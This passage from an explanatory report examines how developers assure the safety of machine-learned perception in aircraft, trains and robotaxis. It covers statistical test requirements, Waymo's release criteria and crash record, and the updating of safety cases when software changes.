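The design allows the detector 12 images in which to recognise each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. At that speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and it needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for recognising the sign.

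In Pai's design, the software confirms a sign when the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The failure probability reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1, which lowers the failure probability to about 0.5 in 10,000. The network must therefore detect the sign in at least 90% of images.

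The result depends heavily on how many detections the software demands. The same formula gives these figures for a network that misses the sign in 10% of images:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Missed signs per 10,000 | Within the limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 5.4 | No |
| 8 | 43 | No |

The calculation behind the table leaves out false warnings, which become more likely when developers require fewer detections. The table therefore makes requiring as few as possible look best. Pai assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a "No Entry" sign, and accepts that the requirements are too optimistic until the method covers false detections.

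Pai also works out how much test data the developers need. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that an error rate measured on a sample differs much from the true rate. To keep the chance of a difference larger than ε below δ, testers need at least this many independent images:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. With these values, testers need 26,393 images. They cannot reach that number by filming a few thousand signs and using all 12 images of each, because images of the same sign are not independent.

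The calculation of *p* has the same weakness, because a network tends to repeat its mistakes in successive images of the same object. Under the independence assumption, a network that misses 2% of images would miss fewer than one sign in a billion, which is not credible for image recognition. If instead the network gets either all 12 images of a sign right or all 12 wrong, it could meet the 90% requirement and still miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

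Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements as long as nobody relies on it to verify the finished component. This defence works only if testers measure how often the component misses a sign over a whole approach, rather than inferring it from the figure for single images. Pai does not train or test a network.

Pai's paper revises a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required detections in at least 5 of 12 images. Pai's formula gives a miss rate of about 4 signs in 10,000 for that combination, twice the limit. Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a failure of the whole warning function. Both are mistakes in ordinary safety analysis and would matter just as much if the detector were hand-written code.

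### safe.trAIn: replacing a train driver's eyes

Driverless trains already run on closed systems such as metros. On an open regional line, the driver has to watch for people and obstacles on the track. In safe.trAIn, a publicly funded project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025, 16 German organisations led by Siemens studied how a learned detector could take over this task. The research institute Fraunhofer IKS led the development of the safety case. Three TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical equipment, also took part.

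Zeller (2025) describes the *safe.trAIn* project, which considered two hazards: hitting a person on the track, and hitting something heavy enough to injure passengers, such as a tree or a car. The safety target is to be as good overall as a human driver. Because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, the project counts failures per obstacle instead of per hour, and allows a failure rate of 1%. It plans to measure this rate over a set of scenarios. If each scenario counts once, near-identical images aren't counted as separate tests, but the measured rate then depends on how difficult the scenarios are.

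The design combines cameras and lidar with satellite positioning and a map. Some of its detectors are learned and others use conventional algorithms, so that they are less likely to fail together. One learned component labels each pixel of the camera image as track or not track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through the safety argument for this component as an example and leaves out the rest of the system for simplicity.

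The safety argument rests on the development process, the redundant design, tests with real and simulated data, monitoring in operation, and evidence that the system gives correct answers for good reasons. To check those reasons, engineers calculate which parts of an image most influenced the track detector and compare them with the actual position of the track. This could expose a network that recognises track by the gravel or bushes beside it. Zeller notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting the scores from a related method, which tests whether a network has learned concepts such as "human on rail".

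For the development process, the project listed 22 known ways in which AI can undermine safety, such as wrong labels or too little of some kind of data. The engineers turn each one into specific requirements, set a threshold where they can, and collect evidence that the system meets it. They often have to set the threshold by expert judgement, because nobody can calculate how much a given weakness affects the train's safety.

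Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods adequate for 17 of the 22 concerns and think one does not apply. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

- Simulated images differ from real ones, and the project could not show that the difference was harmless.
- The detector may be unreliable in rare situations, which engineers first need a way to find.
- The project did not address how to measure and monitor the system's uncertainty.
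- Conditions may change after release. Methods for detecting this exist, but the project did not apply them to the train.

These gaps affect much of the remaining evidence. For example, railway developers have few real recordings of people or fallen trees in front of trains, so they need to test with simulated ones. They cannot judge how much those tests show without knowing how realistic the simulated recordings are.

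Neither Zeller's slides nor the paper with Schnitzer reports what share of obstacles the system detected. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. TÜV NORD considers the approach suitable in principle, but found the safety evidence less mature than it would expect for conventional software. It wants more thorough work in many places, most importantly on whether the safety measures are as effective as the developers claim.

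TÜV NORD also points out that the project did not examine the software used for training. A fault in that software can change the model's behaviour, and its effects are harder to find than those of a faulty tool in conventional development, which engineers can look for in the code.

Röhrig (2025) reports in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, TÜV Rheinland's final report, that missing test data delayed the project. The partners extended the project by three months, but the final safety case was still ready only near the end, which left the assessors little time.

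A railway that wanted to use such a system would also have to depart from the European standard for railway software, EN 50716, which advises against machine learning at all four safety integrity levels. Röhrig thinks this is possible if the developer justifies it for the specific application. But the developer would also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements for activities and documents, and would have to show case by case that what it did instead was effective enough. TÜV NORD expects assessors to spend less time checking compliance with rules and more time making individual expert judgements.

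The project did influence standards, as the German electrical engineering association VDE used it to start two specifications, one on terminology and one on describing operating domains. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that, in a separate project called AutomatedTrain, Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn have shown that a train can start up, test itself and drive without a driver on an open network. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German rail digitalisation programme, the project covers trips to and from the sidings, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. A train at that speed can stop in a much shorter distance, so its detectors need less range.

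### Averages that hide weak spots

SMIRK met its overall limits even though its novelty detector kept rejecting the construction worker. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose exposing such weaknesses by dividing the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and recording successes and failures separately for each.

Each record also shows how much is still unknown. In the simplest version, engineers add 2 to the number of observations, then divide the successes, the failures and the added 2 by that total. If a detector finds 9,700 of 10,000 people in clear daylight and 6 of 8 on rainy nights, its combined rate is 97%. For rainy nights alone, however, the method gives 6/10 in favour of the detector, 2/10 against it and 2/10 unknown. The unknown share for clear daylight is only 0.02%, so the engineers can see that they need more data from rainy nights.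 When they estimate the overall risk, they weight each situation by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues apply this to an object detector trained on a public collection of driving images. They compare it with a single failure rate for all conditions, which hides gaps in the data and situations where the detector performs poorly. So far they have evaluated the method only on individual components. It also needs a lot of data, because every additional condition multiplies the number of situations. Three conditions with two values each give 8 situations, and ten give 1,024. Someone also has to choose the right conditions, since records of weather and light would not have revealed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker.

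### What the published accounts leave out

None of these systems has entered service.

| Project | Stage reached | Data | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Demonstrator in a simulator | Simulated | The project team and peer reviewers |
| Aircraft sign detector (Pai) | Requirements only | None | The author |
| safe.trAIn | Research prototype | Real and simulated | TÜV companies within the project |
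| CUBICS | Method tested on one detector | Simulated and real | The authors |

The SMIRK and safe.trAIn teams worked on different vehicles with different methods, yet both struggled to establish how far results from simulated data apply to the real world. In the SMIRK and aircraft examples, a good score on single images was also a poor guide to whether the whole system avoids harm. Other teams that use cameras can reasonably expect to meet these problems. The accounts provide much weaker evidence about how common the problems are, or how often developers overcome them, because published projects are not a representative sample.

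Liability is one reason. The SMIRK team found that companies were very reluctant to put their names on anything that might suggest they were responsible for the system's safety, and warns that legal discussions can stall a research project completely. The team removed most of the information about which partner did what, and accepts that this weakens the study. SMIRK is a braking system that exists only in a simulator, so a manufacturer with cars on the road has much more to lose by publishing the weak points of its safety case.

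Researchers also choose projects they can finish and describe. Borg and colleagues picked ideal weather and an empty road because they wanted a complete safety case. A team working on a city bus can't make that choice, and its safety case may be too long, incomplete or confidential to publish. If a team abandons a product because it can't show that the product is safe, outsiders may never hear of the project. Nobody can therefore calculate a success rate from the published accounts.

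Authors usually assess their own work, and the accounts of safe.trAIn suggest how much this matters. Zeller states on a summary slide that the project "enables Safe Perception for Driverless Regional Trains", while TÜV NORD reports that the system fell short of its required range and that the evidence was immature. The two statements are compatible, since Zeller was describing methods for future trains, but a reader who saw only the slides would get a much better impression of the project. The TÜV companies published their criticisms in final reports on publicly funded work, whereas a company that pays for its own project can keep an assessor's criticisms private.

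Even the TÜV companies were partners in the project they assessed, and they were judging an example, not deciding whether a train could carry passengers. None of these accounts can show whether a safety case correctly predicted real failures. To find out, researchers would have to compare the predicted rate of missed pedestrians, signs or obstacles with the rate in service.

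## How much testing is enough before and after release?

Dangerous failures of a well-designed system are rare, so engineers need a lot of operating data to measure how often they happen. A short calculation gives the minimum, which for the most serious failures is more than any developer can collect before release. Developers therefore combine test mileage with other evidence and keep collecting data after release.

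### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is:

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

Testers want a run so long that a system with failure rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

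After a failure-free run of that length, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *r*. This means that a system with a failure rate of *r* or higher would complete a run that long without failing at most one time in 20, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

Testers need 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months of continuous running, to support a claim that a system fails no more than once per 1,000 hours on average. For the aviation limit of one failure per billion hours, they need 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to log that many.

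Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no worse than the national one. The US rate was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise it to 294 million.

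The website Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. Using its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, the test would need about 9% more miles. The confidence level affects the required mileage much more. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough.

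All these figures assume that no one dies during the test. One death would raise the requirement at the 2025 rate from 272 million miles to about 430 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. Developers can learn about injuries much sooner because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries.

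### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every mile as an independent chance to fail, but cars with the same software tend to repeat one another's mistakes, much as a network tends to repeat its own in successive images. A thousand cars driving the same few streets in the same week therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent miles would.

The test miles must also resemble the miles the system will drive in service. Thomas (2016) points out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that a comparison with human drivers is valid only if the system encounters the same conditions as often as they do. The US death rate includes deaths on icy rural roads at night, so it is not a fair benchmark for a fleet that has driven only in sunny suburbs.

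Finally, the formula assumes that the system stays the same. A fleet covering 5 million miles a week would need just over a year to drive 272 million miles. If the developer changes the software during that year, the later miles belong to a different system, and strictly speaking the count starts again. The developer can still count the earlier miles by arguing that the update did not affect anything relevant, but the claim then depends on that argument as well as on the driving. This is hard to argue for a retrained neural network, because its behaviour may have changed on any input.

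### Evidence that takes fewer miles

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also test the situations in which a car could hurt someone. The National Academies committee describes a catalogue of scenarios meant to cover the whole operating domain, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway. Developers can set a separate error limit for each scenario according to the harm it could cause. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in one scenario, they need about 3,000 varied runs without a failure. Converting the results into a rate per mile is harder, because developers must also know how often each scenario occurs, and the catalogue may be incomplete.

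Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, because those aren't in the records of human crashes.

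Simulation gives developers far more mileage than they could get on the road. By January 2024, Waymo had driven tens of millions of autonomous miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation (Waymo, 2024). But developers can't simply put simulated miles into the formula. If simulated pedestrians always walk at a steady speed, that error affects every simulated mile, and more simulated driving will not expose it. Developers therefore have to validate the simulator, for example by recreating real drives in it and comparing stopping distances and detection rates. Even a simulator that matches ordinary drives well may be wrong about rare crashes, which are the main reason for simulating.

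On a closed course, engineers can test real sensors and brakes by having a dummy step out from behind a parked van. They can repeat this hundreds of times, though not millions, and can also use the measurements to check the simulator.

Testing a self-driving car on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel exposes it to situations nobody planned. But by intervening, the driver prevents many of the failures that the developer wants to count. Developers therefore simulate afterwards what the car would have done without the intervention, so the results of road tests depend partly on simulation.

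In shadow mode, new software runs in the background while a person or an older version drives, so testing it adds no risk. Developers study the cases where its choices differ from the driver's. This works well for checking whether the software detected a pedestrian, but less well for evaluating driving decisions, because the new software never acts on them. For example, if it would have braked earlier than the driver did, developers can't see how the car behind would have reacted.

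Developers then release the system in stages. Waymo began driving a new Hyundai model in 2026 with a specialist on board. In four new cities, it planned to carry only employees at first once it removed the specialists from its cars. In Houston, it served people from a waiting list for about six months before opening to everyone. An early stage can only reveal fairly common problems. A million miles without an injury shows, at 95% confidence, that the injury rate is below 3 per million miles, which is still several times the US rate of reported injuries that RAND used. The main benefit of releasing in stages is that fewer people are exposed if the developer's predictions are wrong.

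### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Waymo employees Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, describes twelve criteria for these decisions. Waymo applies them to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

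| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | The risk from requirements that have not passed their tests |
| Collision avoidance | Performance against a reference driver when another road user creates a conflict |
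| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car would stop improperly, drive too slowly or get stranded |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
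| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring in service finds new risks and leads to action |

Several of these draw on the methods above. For collision avoidance, Waymo's reference driver is a model of a sober, attentive person. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes people who are impaired or distracted. The predicted collision rate combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would have happened if someone had not intervened. For high-severity situations, Waymo also tracks how quickly its testers discover new ones. If that rate stays steady, many probably remain undiscovered.

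Each method has an owner, who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can attach conditions, such as excluding denser fog, capping the fleet's mileage, or shifting more of that mileage to cities where the company is more confident in the system. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

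The board has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to reduce such different risks to a single number, so the board relies on judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a whole deployment.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Readers can therefore judge whether Waymo measures sensible things, but cannot tell what results it would accept. The decision-makers also all work for Waymo. The best outside check would be to compare the collision rates Waymo predicted before each release with the rates that followed. Waymo says its crash data confirm its predictions, but it publicly compares those data with human drivers' crash data.

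### Acceptable risk and the average driver

To pass such a review, a system must meet acceptance criteria, which state how much risk the developer will tolerate. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448 uses them. The developer first sets a criterion, such as at most one dangerous event in a million kilometres, and then a validation target, which is the evidence needed to support it. At 95% confidence, that target would be 3 million kilometres without such an event.

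One possible criterion is a positive risk balance, which means causing fewer crashes on average than human drivers do. Waymo's overall goal is instead the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the main car industry standards define safety.

A robotaxi fleet that halves total injuries in a city has a positive risk balance even if it injures more cyclists than human drivers did. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, calls this added danger to cyclists "risk transfer". *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) also lists negligent driving among the problems that a net failure rate doesn't show. A developer aiming for the absence of unreasonable risk can treat either problem as a reason not to release, even if total injuries would fall.

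The weakness of this goal is that somebody has to decide what is unreasonable. Being safer than human drivers sounds measurable, but Nouri and colleagues note that this goal doesn't specify how much safer, or which drivers to compare against. They also report Koopman and Widen's objection that neither goal deals adequately with situations that call for moral judgement.

### The record after 271 million miles

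By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes on all roads except freeways with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

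| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The injury result is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 183 crashes, random variation makes Waymo's rate uncertain by only about 15% either way. Three serious crashes are a much smaller sample, but the true average for that distance is unlikely to be above 9, and even 9 would be about 85% below the human figure.

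Waymo's record does not show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the 2025 US rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be about a million miles short of 95% confidence that its rate was lower. With one death, its true rate could be anything from a tiny fraction of the human rate to almost twice that rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, and using a local rate might require more miles. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries.

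A low injury rate is still encouraging, and Waymo points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. But a system could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal high-speed crashes, and counting minor injuries can't rule that out.

The figures also combine every software version Waymo has used without a driver. The company says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers combine different manufacturers' products when they study automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is a reasonable way to measure the benefit so far, but the 82% is an average over past versions, and the current one may be better or worse.

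Safety comparisons need crash rates as well as crash counts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a self-driving car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving people actually do, and that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Comparing with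 recent models helps address the objection that Waymo's cars do better simply because they are newer, but it doesn't isolate careful drivers.

People often fail to report crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to account for them. The true share in its cities may differ. Without any correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

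Robotaxis may also drive in different places and at different times from other cars. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. If they do a smaller share, it overstates the advantage.

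Robotaxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt, but this probably explains little of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is almost the same.

Waymo runs the comparison itself and chose the outcomes and adjustments. But the crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Its methods have also appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The objections so far cast more doubt on the size of the injury reduction than on whether there was one. It is harder to justify extending the result to new conditions. The comparison excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

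### What the averages missed

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, starting with a limited group of riders. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that one of the company's engineering directors had already pointed out that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can be different there. Construction and police activity both soon caused trouble.

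In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had been entering construction zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) says the company's June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. The recall covered nearly 3,900 vehicles. Waymo resumed freeway driving in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

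On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in every other market but continued testing with specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

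Waymo said that the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have added to its crash counts even if the comparison had included freeways. Workers could still have been hit if they had been in the way. Three cars entered the same closure, which also shows why miles driven by one fleet are not independent.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes similar problems. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms extended. A month earlier, Baron had reported that the company's co-chief executive called one such incident an "edge case". In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, a fault that also led to a recall.

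The release criteria are better suited than the crash comparison to finding such faults, because they cover traffic rules, severe situations and monitoring in service. Monitoring led to a pause and a recall in May and June. Waymo put its cars back on freeways in July, but the DMV says the November incidents happened despite the corrective action, so the company's evidence that the repair worked was apparently not good enough.

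The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. More ordinary freeway driving would be weak evidence, because the cars would rarely encounter a closure. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a car entering the closure. It could stage many of these on a test track if the cones, signs and lane markings were as inconsistent as they are on real roads.

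## How is safety maintained when the software keeps changing?

Developers of cars and robots now update their products after release to fix faults, add functions and widen the operating domain. Waymo's failed repair for construction zones was one such update. Many developers use DevOps, which combines development and operations so that teams repeatedly release software, watch how it performs and improve it. The conventional safety life cycle, however, assumes that the design is finished at some point, and any later change can invalidate parts of the hazard analysis, test results and safety case.

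A carmaker that needs months to approve an update leaves a known fault on the road for months, but a rushed update can introduce a worse fault. Nouri and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, a modification of an existing aircraft, as a case where speed and competitiveness took priority over thorough safety work. People died, and the model was grounded worldwide. They also cite an estimate by Munk and Schweizer that updating a safety case for one bug fix can take up to two weeks. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, compares a new build with its current stable version every week. If each of those builds needed a two-week update to the safety case, the backlog would keep growing.

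### Following one retrained detector

Suppose a carmaker finds that its pedestrian detector often misses road workers in high-visibility clothing. The team collects several thousand images of road workers and retrains the network. Retraining may change every parameter in the network, even though nobody has edited the code.

The team starts with an impact analysis, which identifies the parts of the system and the evidence that a change affects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists the changes that call for one, including retraining, recalibrating a sensor, changing a robot's tools, admitting new users and discovering a new hazard. The analysis is quick only if the developer has kept good records. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which component versions each check covered, with a rule that marks the check as stale when one of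 those versions changes. In the example, all the detector's accuracy results become stale, as do the results for any novelty detector that learned from the old images. The car's braking-distance measurements remain valid.

Next, the team repeats the old tests and adds new ones for road workers. It also has to compare the two versions case by case, because a better average score can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector missed 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test set and the new one misses 150. Those 150 could be 100 people whom the old detector also missed and 50 whom it found. If most of the 50 are children at dusk, the update has made road workers safer but put children at greater risk.

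The developer may also have to repeat the tests on every variant of the car. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) describes a shortcut and tries it on 224 simulated product variants. When different vehicles behave similarly in a scenario, testers run only the most critical case and assume its result holds for the others. For two updates to adaptive cruise control, the shortcut with cautious settings saved simulation time and still caught every failure. For three updates to lane keeping, it also saved time but was noticeably worse at detecting failures. A developer would need to run the full set of tests at least occasionally to find out how many failures the shortcut misses.

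The team then updates the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing the new version with the previous one, using regression tests, incident trends and dated records that link back to earlier versions. Such a comparison is easier to support than a claim about absolute safety, but small losses can add up. If each update is allowed to lower the pedestrian detection rate by half a percentage point, ten updates could take it from 96% to 91% without any of them failing the comparison. The team should therefore also check each version against the original requirement.

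Developers can reduce the rewriting by dividing the safety case into modules joined by contracts. For example, the argument about the braking software might assume that the detector finds 95% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the retrained detector still does, the braking argument can stay as it is. But the contract must cover everything the other modules rely on. The warehouse robot's safety depended on how often its camera and laser scanner failed together. A retrained camera detector could miss fewer people overall but more in dust, and developers would not detect this from a contract that covered only its average miss rate.

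Once a review board or outside assessor approves the update, the carmaker can try it in shadow mode and release it in stages. The carmaker then monitors the cars to test the claims in the safety case. If the team claimed that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 road workers, the team could count how often lidar picks up a person-sized object at a roadworks site and the camera reports nothing. If the count exceeded the limit, the team would investigate. Meanwhile, the carmaker could keep its cars away from roadworks or restore the old software, although that would bring back the original fault.

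### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a regulator to approve every retraining could delay updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits a plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites the guiding principles for such plans that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published in 2023.

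For example, a plan for software that finds fractures in X-rays might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 95% of fractures, both overall and in each age group. Extending the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan.

This removes the wait for approval, but the manufacturer still has to do the testing. The plan also works only for changes that someone can foresee and describe, so it helps with routine retraining much more than with an urgent fix for an unexpected hazard. Testing each retrained version also reveals a little more about test images that should stay hidden from the developers, so the manufacturer needs fresh images for as long as it keeps updating the product.

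### Eleven obstacles and 26 proposed solutions

Nouri and colleagues, from Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and Volvo Cars, reviewed the literature on DevOps for automated driving. They searched three research databases and Google Scholar for texts that mentioned safety, automated driving, DevOps or its machine-learning equivalent, and either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. The first author assessed the results, and the second checked every included text and a sample of the excluded ones.

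Nouri's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (2026), reports that the review team screened 319 papers, selected 59 and found three more by following citations, for a total of 62. The review's conclusion refers to "319 extracted studies", which makes the evidence sound about five times as large as it is.

The team sorted the obstacles into 11 groups and matched them with 26 solutions, some of which appear here:

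| Obstacle | Examples of proposed solutions |
|---|---|
| Safety specialists work apart from developers | Put someone with safety training in each development team |
| Requirements change in every cycle | Use operating data alongside written requirements |
| Engineers update safety analyses by hand | Link the analyses to each other and to field data |
| The architecture changes more slowly than the software | Isolate safety-related software from other programs |
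| Testing takes too long | Simulation, shadow mode and automated tests |
| Operation brings unforeseen conditions | Runtime monitors and automatic incident reports |
| The safety case goes out of date | Modules, contracts and continuous updating |
| Assessment comes at the end | Review the work during development |
| It is hard to trace what a change affects | Machine-readable links between requirements, designs and tests |
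| Safety tools lag behind programming tools | Connect them to the tools developers already use |
| Safety and cybersecurity measures can conflict | Analyse both together |

Many of these solutions depend on others. For example, a team can't automate impact analysis until it has linked its requirements, designs and tests in a form that software can read. Automation also adds assurance work. ISO 26262 requires developers to justify their confidence in software tools, and if a tool could introduce an error that nobody would detect, they may have to validate it before using it.

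The review is more useful as a list of ideas than as evidence that they work. Nouri and colleagues call for more research on how effective the solutions are and how much of each problem they cover. They found no source that disputed any of the challenges or solutions. In a field with many competing methods, this probably means few researchers have tested one another's proposals. The search only covered sources that gave the name or number of a car safety standard, so it would have missed relevant work on aircraft or medical devices. Nouri and colleagues also identify requirements engineering for DevOps and updates that involve hardware as gaps.

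### Engineers who know the specification, in firms that don't use it

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's AI safety specification, sets 49 requirements that anyone claiming conformity must meet. In their master's thesis at Chalmers, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) asked how carmakers and suppliers apply the specification when they release software continuously. They wrote the thesis in partnership with IBM and interviewed 12 safety engineers, researchers and other industry professionals.

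Some participants had read the specification or heard of it, but their organisations mostly had no formal procedures for conforming to it. No law requires conformance, and the text is likely to change, so a firm that follows it closely now may have to redo the work. One participant called the relationship between standards and industry a "chicken and egg thing", because the specification needs industry experience to mature, while firms are waiting for it to mature.

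The participants had much more experience with the older ISO 26262, and described similar difficulties with it. Some teams write the software first and the requirements and hazard analysis afterwards, too late for the analysis to shape the design. One participant, an industry researcher, considered it senseless to write a safety case for each of thousands of updates, and said that auditors usually accept evidence that a firm is doing some of the work. The same person said of full compliance, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." One person's opinion can't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to treat a firm's claim of compliance as proof that it met every requirement.

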